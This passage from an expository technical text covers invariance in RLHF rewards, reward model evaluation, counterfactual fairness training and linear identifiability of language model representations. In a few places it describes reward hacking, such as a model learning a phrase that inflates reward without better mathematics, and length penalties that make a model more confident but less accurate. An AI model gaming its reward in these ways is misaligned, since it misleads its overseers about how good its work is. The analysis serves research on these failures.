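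Agrawal and colleagues show in their invariance proposition that the advantages don't change if all these sums for a prompt change from $c$ to $a\,c + b$ with $a > 0$. For example, a model might learn to use a phrase that adds the same amount to the sum of any response containing it, without improving the mathematics. Once all the model's responses contain the phrase, training no longer rewards it. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with objectives built from absolute scores, which generally lack the invariance.

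The protection doesn't apply while only some responses contain the phrase. Those responses score higher than the rest of the group and get a higher advantage, so the model can still learn the habit. The proposition also applies only to the sums, not to the original step scores. Suppose one response has a single step with a score of 1, and another has two steps with scores of 0.5 each. The first step of each response has a sum of 1. Adding 1 to every step score changes these sums to 2 and 3, so the longer response now looks better. Constant bonuses caused the same problem in episodes of different lengths.

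VeriGate improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Those gains come from the whole method, including the extra feedback on hard problems, so they don't measure the effect of the invariance alone.

### Different prompts and different people

Suppose a reward model gives 5 to a recipe and 3 to an answer about tax law. We can't conclude that the recipe is the better response. The training data compare recipes with recipes and tax answers with tax answers, so adding 10 to every tax answer's score would fit the data equally well. We can't use these comparisons to check whether the network's offset between the two prompts is right.

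To compare rewards across prompts, we have to choose what zero means, and reasonable choices can give different results. Suppose the reference model answers prompt P with two equally likely responses that score 2 and 1. It answers prompt Q with either a good response that scores 0, with probability 0.9, or a terrible one that scores −10, with probability 0.1. The table compares the better response to each prompt under two conventions for zero, with $\lambda = 1$.

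| Convention | Better response to P | Better response to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average score under the reference is zero | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DPO's convention, $\lambda\log Z$ is zero | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The first convention measures how far a response exceeds the average, and the terrible response greatly lowers Q's average. The second measures how much the best policy raises a response's probability, and the probability of Q's good response has little room to rise. A third convention assigns zero reward to a particular response, such as one written by a person. We can't tell from any of these conventions which answer people would prefer. For that, we would need data that link the prompts, such as ratings on a common scale.

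Average rewards also can't be reliably compared when they cover different prompts. If two models answer the same prompts, shifts that depend only on the prompt cancel in the comparison. But if one model answers easy questions and the other answers hard ones, the shifts can determine which model has the higher average.

People's rewards differ in their units as well as their zeros. Suppose one annotator prefers response A to response B 73% of the time, which is a reward gap of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model, and a second prefers B to A 69% of the time, a gap of 0.8. The average reward is higher for A. If the second annotator becomes more careful and prefers B 83% of the time, that gap grows to 1.6 and the average is higher for B, even though nobody's values have changed. The model treats consistency as strength of preference, so a more consistent person has more influence on the average.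 The same problem arose earlier when adding two people's utilities.

An analyst can estimate a separate slope and offset for each annotator, but someone must still decide how to combine them. Lamparth and colleagues describe a set of expert comparisons whose published labels omit these estimates, so nobody who trains on the labels can recover the annotators' scales.

### Measuring what a reward model relies on

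Reward models often give longer responses higher scores. A natural way to measure this is to fit a line that predicts score from length across responses to many prompts. But adding the same constant to every score for one prompt can change the slope, even though it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt or which policy is best.

For example, suppose responses of 100 and 200 tokens (short pieces of text) to one prompt score 1 and 0, and responses of 500 and 600 tokens to another prompt score 5 and 4. A line fitted to all four points rises by 0.88 per 100 tokens. If we subtract 4 from both scores for the second prompt, the fitted line falls by 0.06 per 100 tokens. Within each prompt, the longer response scores 1 less than the shorter one both before and after the shift.

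Lamparth and colleagues propose a measure that has this invariance. For each prompt, they subtract the average score from every score and the average length from every length, then fit the line. In the example, the slope is −1 both times. The method also works for several features at once, such as length and confidence.

A correction based on the wrong measure can be harmful. Someone who saw the slope of 0.88 might subtract 0.88 points from the score for every 100 tokens. But longer responses to the same prompt already lost 1 point per 100 tokens, so they would now lose 1.88.

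Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length to five reward models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. The average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was larger in size than before.

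A correction that works on the test data can still fail in training. In another experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a language model with 3 billion parameters, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response. This penalty differs between responses to the same prompt, so it isn't a permissible shift. The table compares results with no penalty and with the largest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

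| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The responses became shorter, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They prove that no score calculated only from a fixed distribution of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true reward. The cases in their proof have identical test data and differ only in the reference model. So a shift-invariant measure removes one source of error, but the tester also has to look at responses from the trained model.

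Removing a feature from the reward usually also changes the scale of the scores, which acts like a change in the penalty weight in the formula for the best policy. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling the corrected reward to its original scale, to separate this effect from that of removing the feature.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores for each prompt, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same accuracy as scores of 1.01 and 1. With a uniform reference and $\lambda = 1$, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.731 in the first case and 0.5025 in the second.

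*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the spread of the scores also affects how fast a model learns. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce, the objective is almost flat and training is slow. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores for each prompt at the start of training, averaged over prompts. If $v$ falls to an eighth of its value, this lower bound doubles.

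To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They also made a version of that reward that ranked all responses the same way but gave them scores closer together. They normalised all the rewards in the same way, so the two versions differed in more than overall scale.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Variance |
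|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.000 | 0.256 |
| True reward with less separation | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| Five learned reward models | 0.587 to 0.660 | 0.314 to 0.630 |

Training on the two perfectly accurate rewards produced different policies. Training on the one with less separation raised the true reward much more slowly, and did worse than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage disappears with enough training, because the true reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may fall.

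Razin and colleagues used a policy-gradient method that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which GRPO does. If the scores for each prompt had shrunk by a constant factor, GRPO would have restored them exactly, along with any noise they contained, but it can't undo uneven compression. Best-of-n selection would have picked the same response under either perfectly accurate reward, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that use.

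Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes, but some mistakes can matter more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that a wrong score has little effect if the language model almost never produces the response being scored. Some errors even help. For example, if the model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, training can stall on the mediocre answer for a long time, so scoring that answer too low can speed up progress towards the excellent one. The paper's versions of accuracy, which account for how harmful each error is, usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some settings.

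A reward model's benchmark ranking can also be only weakly related to how well it trains a policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the performance of policies trained on those models using PPO. The rank correlation was 0.37 for its own benchmark, and 0.14 and 0.03 for the other two.

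## Requiring values to ignore irrelevant changes in the situation

So far we have changed the reward function, kept the situation fixed, and asked whether behaviour stays the same. We can also keep the reward function fixed and change the situation. Suppose someone asks a language model, "Anna took money from the till. Should I report her?" If we replace Anna with David, most people would want the advice to stay the same. But "a name shouldn't affect the advice" is a claim about what is right, so we can't prove it the way we can prove that adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change how the responses compare.

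### Invariance and equivariance for evaluations

Let $g$ be the change that swaps the two names, along with their pronouns. An evaluation $r$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is invariant under $g$ if

$$r(gx, gy) = r(x, y).$$

The advice itself should be equivariant, which means that swapping the names in the request changes the answer only by the same swap. For example, "report her" has to become "report him". If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to request $x$ and $g$ swaps the names, then $f(gx) = g f(x)$.

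The permissible shifts from the previous section complicate the first definition. Suppose "report" and "ignore" score 5 and 3 when the thief is Anna, and 4 and 2 when it is David. This reward isn't invariant, but subtracting 1 from both of Anna's scores makes it so, and that subtraction changes no comparison and no best policy. A more sensible requirement uses only the gaps between responses:

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = r(gx, gy_1) - r(gx, gy_2).$$

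If David's scores were 4 and 3.5, the gap would be 2 for Anna and 0.5 for David, and no shift could make the gaps equal. With a uniform reference model and a penalty weight of 1, the best policy would recommend reporting Anna 88% of the time and David 62% of the time.

### Prompts that differ only in race or gender

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to train a model to meet this kind of requirement. Counterfactual invariance means that the substance of a response would be the same if an irrelevant attribute of the person were different. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and used a language model to label each pair under a policy they had developed with domain experts:

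| Label | Pairs | What the two responses should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ, because the attribute matters | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

They first checked whether an existing reward model was invariant. They scored each response that mentions neither race nor gender under both prompts of its pair, so only the prompt could change the score.

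| Difference in score for the same response | White minus black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Responses written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Half the difference between them | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The average shift favours white and male prompts, but it has no effect in GRPO, which compares responses only with others to the same prompt. The harm comes from the effect in the last row, even though its numbers are smaller. That row shows the bonus a response gets under the prompt it was written for. Because of this bonus, GRPO trains the model to tailor its answers to race and gender even when neither is relevant.

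One remedy is reward symmetrisation. Let $x'$ be the other prompt in the pair, and let $\tau$ be a fixed set of rules that swaps the demographic words in a response (while leaving phrases like "Black Friday" alone). Each response gets the average of two scores:

$$r^{\text{pair}}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y) + r(x',\tau(y))\big] = r(x,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta r, \qquad \Delta r = r(x',\tau(y)) - r(x,y).$$

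Demir and colleagues call $\Delta r$ the reward gap. If the reward model adds an arbitrary $c(x)$ to every score under one prompt and $c(x')$ to every score under the other, every averaged score rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}[c(x) + c(x')]$, and GRPO removes this shift when it subtracts the group's mean. So the method doesn't depend on these offsets, which the training comparisons cannot determine.

The averaged reward is exactly invariant, because applying $\tau$ twice restores the original response and swapping the prompts only swaps the two terms. But an invariant reward doesn't guarantee an equivariant policy. If two different answers have the same averaged score, the model can learn to give one to women and the other to men without losing reward. The average also ignores the gap between the two scores, so a response that scores 10 and 2 beats one that scores 5 and 5. After training with symmetrisation,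 one model gave a man a neutral comparison of mortgages and told a woman that women often prefer fixed rates.

Another remedy penalises differences between the two groups of responses directly. Comparing the average score under $x$ with the average under $x'$ would bring the arbitrary offsets back, so the best-performing version makes both comparisons under a single prompt. If $y$ is a response to $x$ and $y'$ a response to $x'$, the method penalises the square of

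$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\tau(y'))\big],$$

and does the same under $x'$. The offset $c(x)$ appears in both averages and cancels. (Equal averages still don't guarantee equal advice, since a stereotyped answer and a bland one can have the same score.)

Demir and colleagues tested these methods on a model with 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that mention no people, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO on invariant pairs. Each run took about 30 hours on three large GPUs. Ordinary GRPO made the responses more helpful but less even-handed on all four of the study's criteria: substance, assumed ability, tone, and unrequested comments about race or gender. The same-prompt penalty scored highest overall for even-handedness, and every method ended with about the same general reward as ordinary GRPO.

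None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before GRPO. On a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups grew under every method. When the training also included dependent pairs and prompts without people, the final gap was as large with the same-prompt penalty as without it, and the penalised model correctly answered fewer of the questions that required treating groups differently. The even-handedness scores are also rather noisy. The three language models that assigned them showed only fair agreement beyond chance, and each judge saw one response at a time and had to imagine the other.

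### The same command in two notations

In robotics, simple arithmetic can show that a difference is irrelevant. If a robot's joint is at 30 degrees, "go to 40" and "turn by 10" are the same command. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, trained world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action, on commands written as target positions (absolute notation). They then tested the models on the same commands written as changes in position (relative notation). Each model predicted a representation of the camera image four seconds later, and the table shows where the true image ranked among 384 candidates (1 is perfect).

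| Task | Notation used in training | Other notation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, cabinet | 6.2 | 61.5 |
| Two-armed robot, coffee | 4.0 | 53.3 |
| Pushing an object on a flat surface | 66.2 | 169.8 |

In the cabinet task, the model picked the right action out of 32 candidates 53% of the time in the notation it was trained on and 15% of the time in the other. Nothing in its training indicated that the numbers were only a notation, so it wasn't trained to treat the two alike. Increasing the training set from 150 to 1,200 examples made the model much better in the notation it was trained on but hardly changed how well its predictions in the two notations agreed.

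Training on both notations mostly repaired this. The rank in the other notation fell from 61.5 to 6.0, and the model picked the right action 40% of the time. Adding a penalty for disagreement raised the worst-case agreement from 0.78 to 0.995, where 1 means identical predictions. Karim and Chlon report that the penalty lowers accuracy in the original notation by about three percentage points. Joint training and the penalty together lower it by 12 points, from 53% for the model trained on that notation alone to 41%.

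Karim and Chlon proposed four kinds of change that a model should ignore, but their own test ruled out three of them. One of those three was the choice of camera. The true image ranked 6.6 on average with one camera and 23.3 with another, so the cameras don't carry the same information. Karim and Chlon prove that a model that must predict the same thing from either view can't do better than the less informative view allows, so requiring invariance to the camera would have wasted the better camera's extra information.

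### Two proposals for moral invariance

Two forum proposals would apply the same idea to values in general. *Moral gauge theory* starts from the worry that a reward learned from human ratings may fail in unfamiliar situations, and suggests that a reward with the right symmetries would generalise better. Its model is electromagnetism. There, a field $\phi$ assigns a complex number to each point, and we can rotate the angle of that number by a different amount at every point,

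$$\phi(x) \;\mapsto\; e^{i\alpha(x)}\phi(x),$$

without changing anything observable, provided that a second field compensates for the rotations. Physicists call each choice of angles a gauge. The size $|\phi(x)|^2$ is the same in every gauge. In the proposal, $\phi$ scores the moral content of a text, each moral framework is a choice of gauge, and the moral truth is whatever all the frameworks share.

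The post contains no experiment. Its author concedes that it doesn't name the group of transformations, give a way to find the correct symmetries, or have a definite plan for implementation. In the comments, the author discusses Timothy Nguyen's critique of a gauge theory of economics and agrees that the moral version, like the economic one, has no clearly correct choice of compensating field. The author sees this difficulty as useful, arguing that we should discard any reward function that has no suitable invariant.

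Taking the electromagnetic version literally creates a more basic problem. Rotating by 180 degrees multiplies $\phi$ by −1, which turns approval into disapproval. If one framework gives an act a score of 1 and another gives it −1, $|\phi|^2 = 1$ in both cases. The invariant then preserves the fact that the act matters morally, but not whether it is right or wrong. A different group might avoid this, but choosing one means deciding which moral disagreements are real and which are only differences in notation.

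The other proposal, *Alignment from equivariance II*, uses diagrams instead of physics. One kind of arrow leads from a request to the AI's answer, and another connects requests or answers that people regard as matching, such as the same case with a different name. The AI follows the rule if both routes around the diagram lead to the same answer, which is the equation $f(gx) = g f(x)$ again. Critics pointed out that moral rules are about what a sentence means, but a slight change of wording can completely change how a language model represents the sentence internally.

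*Alignment from equivariance II* proposes a translation test. We ask a model a yes-or-no question such as "Should I do X?", have it translate the question into German, and ask again. The model passes if its two answers match, as "yes" and "ja" do. For longer answers, the model itself judges whether they are reasonable translations of each other. The paper reports no trials, so it doesn't show how often language models would pass. A model could fail because it translated badly, or pass because it answers "yes" to everything.

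Related methods already existed for language models. *Equi-Tuning* (2022) defined a kind of fairness using a group that replaces each word in a list such as "man, woman" with the next word in the list. *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (2023) used a relaxed version because perfect equivariance caused problems such as losing track of which person a pronoun refers to.

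### Too much invariance leaves only constants

Every invariance we require removes a distinction that the evaluation could have made. An invariant evaluation must give the same value to every point in an orbit. If the transformations can carry any outcome to any other, then for any outcomes $a$ and $b$ there is a $g$ with $b = ga$, so

$$r(b) = r(ga) = r(a),$$

and the evaluation is constant. Every policy is then optimal, and the evaluation can't guide any choice.

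The problem remains even if only the gaps must be invariant. If one of the transformations leaves the prompt unchanged and swaps two responses, the gap between them must equal its own negative, so it is zero.

Invariance requirements that look harmless can add up to one that nobody would ask for outright. Suppose we decide that a difference of one cent never affects how wrong a theft is. A theft of €100 is then exactly as wrong as a theft of €99.99, and after 10,000 such steps it is as wrong as taking nothing. We can avoid this by letting each cent change the evaluation slightly, but then the evaluation is no longer strictly invariant.

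The robot commands have the same problem. With the joint at 30 degrees, "go to 40" is 40 in absolute notation and 10 in relative notation. But 10 in absolute notation means "go to 10". A model that receives only the numbers and must make the same prediction for a command in both notations therefore has to predict the same result for going to 40 and going to 10. Karim and Chlon claim that invariance has no downside whenever each notation can be worked out from the other, but this also requires that either the input identifies the notation or the two notations never produce the same numbers.

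Imposing an invariance can reduce accuracy even when the invariance is correct. In another of their experiments, a network classified a simulated fluid whose physics doesn't depend on how we rotate it or number its particles. Training the network to match its average prediction over such changes cut its accuracy from 86% to 46% when it received raw coordinates, but barely reduced it when the network received a description of the fluid that already ignored rotation and numbering.

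### Who decides what is irrelevant

For moral evaluations, we can't tell whether a change is irrelevant by deriving one description from another. "A stranger's child is drowning" and "my child is drowning" differ only in whose child it is. Under a strictly impartial theory, that difference doesn't affect whom one should save, but most parents would disagree. Choosing the group of transformations that values must ignore is therefore partly a choice between moral theories.

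Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels encode "contestable normative claims", and plan to release the prompt pairs without the rubrics or the evaluation splits to avoid presenting the labels as ground truth. *Alignment from equivariance II* also says that what counts as a detail is subjective, and leaves the decision to the people in charge of the AI.

People who disagree about hard moral questions, such as those involving strangers' children, still agree about many others. Hardly anyone thinks that an unrelated sentence or the weather affects whether a lie was wrong. We can test models on these cases without settling the hard ones, and some models fail. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) inserted 60 emotionally charged but irrelevant images and stories into moral benchmarks and found that they could shift models' judgements by over 30%,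 even in unambiguous scenarios. Reward models have similar weaknesses. *reWordBench* (2025) tests them on transformed inputs, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes large drops in accuracy after even minor edits.

A failure like this is informative as long as the change is irrelevant. Some *reWordBench* edits may not be, since one deletes a random word. The result also depends on which part of the answer we compare. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added irrelevant material to prompts for eight models. The added material often changed how many morally relevant features the models listed, but generally not the moral content of the lists.

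Passing such a test is harder to interpret than failing it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reworded a well-known insider trading scenario in morally irrelevant ways. The rewording strongly affected the decisions of four models, while three others never broke the rules in 27,000 trials. Those three may have stable moral dispositions, or they may have learned to refuse that published scenario however it is worded.

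We can tell these explanations apart only by adding cases where the answer should change, as Demir and colleagues did with their dependent pairs. For the trading scenario, we could add a version in which the tip is already public and the trade is legal. A model that refuses this trade too passed the first test by ignoring whether the trade is legal.

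## What a network's outputs determine about its representations

Tests of a model's answers can't always distinguish a stable disposition from a memorised refusal, so researchers also look inside the network, often for a direction in the space of internal activations that corresponds to a concept such as truth. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that high-level concepts correspond to such directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work by Marks and Tegmark in which a simple linear formula separated true statements from false ones across many topics. But some facts about such a direction depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

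### From a representation to token scores

For any text $x$, a language model computes a list of $m$ numbers $f(x)$, its final representation of the text. It also stores an output vector $g(y)$, another list of $m$ numbers, for every token $y$ that could come next. The token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two lists: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The scores then give the probabilities:

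$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Now multiply every representation by an invertible matrix $A$ and every output vector by the inverse transpose $A^{-\top}$. The two matrices cancel in every score:

$$(Af)^\top (A^{-\top} g) = f^\top A^\top A^{-\top} g = f^\top g.$$

For example, take a model with two-dimensional representations and three tokens, and let

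$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Original | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of text 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Representation of text 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output vector of "yes" | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Output vector of "no" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Output vector of "maybe" | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Scores for text 1 (yes, no, maybe) | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
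| Scores for text 2 (yes, no, maybe) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Cosine between the two texts | 0 | 0.707 |

The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. People often use it to judge how similar a model's representations of two texts are. Here the texts look unrelated in one version and fairly similar in the other, although both versions always produce the same outputs.

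Adding the same vector $c$ to every output vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same amount, $f(x)^\top c$, to every token's score for a given text. Similarly, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change comparisons between responses to that prompt.

### Why nothing else can vary

These changes preserve the outputs. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that, under a condition on the tokens, no other changes to the final representation do. If two models of this form satisfy the condition and give the same probabilities for every text, then $f'(x) = A f(x)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix that is the same for every text $x$.

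The proof uses the fact that the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their scores:

$$\log\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = \big(g(y_1) - g(y_2)\big)^\top f(x).$$

Two models with the same probabilities have the same log-odds. Pick $m$ pairs of tokens, and write the differences between their output vectors as the columns of a matrix $L$ for one model and $L'$ for the other. Then

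$$L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f'(x) = L'^{-\top} L^\top f(x).$$

The matrix in front of $f(x)$ is the same for every text, which is what we had to show.

This works only if $L$ and $L'$ have inverses, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires the output vectors to differ from one another in every direction of the representation space, which takes at least $m + 1$ tokens. If we remove "maybe" from the example, the probabilities depend only on the gap between "yes" and "no", which is twice the first coordinate minus the second. The representations (1, 0) and (2, 2) both give a gap of 2. We could then move each text's representation by a different amount along the line where its gap stays the same, and no single matrix would relate the two versions.

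Language models meet the condition easily. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Their version of the theorem also relates the representations to the output vectors. If the representations also span the whole space, then multiplying them by $A$ requires multiplying the differences between output vectors by $A^{-\top}$.

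Invertible matrices form a group, and the same matrices are permitted whichever model we start from. In this respect they resemble potential shaping more than the broad class of reward changes that merely preserve the best policy. But the group is large. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so $A$ has 589,824 entries, and the outputs don't determine any of them.

The theorem requires exactly equal outputs, and Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that most theory of this kind assumes infinite data and fully converged training. To test what happens in practice, Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and measured how close the models' representations were to being linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of activations in two models that correlate most strongly. The average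 correlation is 1 if one representation is a linear transformation of the other. It was much higher at the last layer than at the three earlier layers they tested, as expected, since the theorem covers only the last layer. In smaller experiments with images, the correlation also rose with more data and wider networks.

### What survives a change of basis

The tools that researchers use on representations depend on different properties staying fixed. A linear probe is a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, trained so that $w^\top f(x) + b$ is positive for texts with some property and negative for the rest. In the original version of the example, the probe $w = (1, -1)$ with no offset gives 1 for text 1 and −1 for text 2. In the transformed version, the same weights would give 1 and 0, while the probe $A^{-\top}w = (1, -2)$ gives the original values of 1 and −1.

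| Property of the final representation | Survives? |
|---|---|
| Some linear probe separates two groups of texts | Yes, with new weights |
| One vector is a weighted sum of others | Yes, with the same weights |
| Two differences between texts are exactly parallel | Yes |
| Angle between two texts or two concepts | No |
| Length of a vector | No |
| Which text is the nearest neighbour of another | No |
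| The value of a particular coordinate | No |

*Beyond the Black Box* describes a more general "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property like those in the first rows holds either in every model with the same output distribution or in none.

The phrase "the direction of a concept" is ambiguous. It can mean the direction of a probe that reads the concept, or of a vector we add to the representation to try to strengthen the concept, a technique called steering. Suppose we steer the example model from text 2 towards text 1 by adding (1, −1). In the original version, the probe is also (1, −1). But the transformation multiplies steering vectors by $A$ and probes by $A^{-\top}$, so in the transformed version the steering vector is (0, −1) and the probe is (1, −2). Whether the two directions coincide therefore depends on the coordinates, but adding the steering vector increases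 the probe's reading by 2 in both versions.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same. For example, a 90-degree angle between two concepts is a fact about the model if representations count as the same only when they differ by a rotation, but not if they can differ by any invertible matrix. This question is easy to overlook because much of the literature uses the hypothesis without testing it. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial share of earlier work treats it mainly as an assumption that justifies linear tools.

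### Choosing an inner product

One response is to choose a better way of measuring angles. In 2024 Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a causal inner product, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates. Two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other. For example, whether a word is English or French can vary independently of whether it refers to a man or a woman. An inner product is causal if it makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular.

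That is a requirement rather than a formula. The concrete version uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary:

$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies this inner product to concepts in different languages. It explains that correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles, and that dividing out the covariance reduces the distortion. It says that independent concepts tend to be approximately orthogonal, which is weaker than the definition requires.

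The formula also removes the dependence on $A$, because when the output vectors change by $A^{-\top}$, the change in $\Sigma^{-1}$ exactly compensates. The matching formula for representations is $f_1^\top \Sigma f_2$. In the example, it gives a cosine of −0.87 between the two texts both before and after the transformation. The inner product also connects probing and steering, because multiplying a concept's direction among the output vectors by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns it into a steering vector.

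This is in effect a canonicalisation, like the ones for rewards. The standard version of a model has output vectors with equal variance in all directions. Rotating these vectors keeps the variance equal, so individual coordinates remain meaningless.

But this inner product is not the only invariant one. The covariance gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, whether common or rare. Weighting tokens by how often they occur would give a different inner product that is also invariant. In the example, counting "maybe" twice changes the cosine from −0.87 to −0.82. Adding a fourth token with output vector (2, 2) changes it to 0, although the relative probabilities of the other three tokens stay the same. A single token among 50,000 would affect the cosine far less, but reweighting the whole vocabulary could change it considerably.

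So the choice rests on an assumption about meaning, that separable concepts should be at right angles, and on the assumption that we can use an unweighted vocabulary to find which directions those are. We can test the second assumption by checking the angles between pairs of concepts we believe are separable, but using the same angles to discover which concepts are separable would be circular.

### Nearly equal outputs

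Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their representations are nearly the same up to a linear map. KL divergence is also used as a penalty in training with a reward model.

The construction gives the output vectors equal lengths and different angles, and places the representation of each input closest to the output vector of its most likely label. For example, an image classifier's labels might lie around a circle, with "truck" between "car" and "ship". A second model swaps some labels, along with their images, so that "truck" lies between "car" and "horse". Both models assign a high probability to "truck" when shown a picture of a truck, but they differ in whether the small remaining probability goes to "ship" or "horse". An invertible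 linear map can stretch or flip the circle, but it can't change which labels are neighbors.

As the output vectors get longer, both models become more confident and the sliver shrinks. The representations stay where they are.

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same argument applies to training. If each input in the data has one correct label, two models can both come as close as we like to the lowest possible loss and still have representations that aren't linearly related.

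Nielsen and colleagues also found reordered labels in networks that weren't constructed to produce them. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and compared two runs with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other, and the mean canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. Nearly equal performance therefore doesn't guarantee similar representations. The two models' outputs weren't nearly equal, though, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The representations also had only two dimensions, which restricts which of the ten classes can be neighbours in a way that hundreds of dimensions wouldn't.

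### Counting the unlikely tokens

KL divergence is barely affected by differences on very unlikely tokens because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion. This adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence, but the token's log-odds against a likely token differ by about 6.9 between the models. Representations are linked to log-odds, so a distance meant to bound how much representations differ has to count such differences without weighting them by probability.

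Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the logits directly. Let $u(x)$ be the list of scores for all tokens, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance is the average of $\lVert u(x) - u'(x) \rVert^2$ over inputs, and the paper proves that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

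The number $\mu_m$ is the variance of the first model's logits in the least variable of the $m$ directions in which they can vary. For example, with 50 dimensions and $\mu_m = 0.5$, a squared distance of 2.5 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. If the logits hardly vary in some direction, the guarantee is weak, because a small error can destroy the correlation in that direction. The paper also proves that a concept a linear probe can read in one model remains approximately readable in the other, with an error proportional to the squared logit distance.

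A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some $\tau$. The bound is

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 then guarantees at best that the squared logit distance is below about 2,300, which is too loose to be of practical use.

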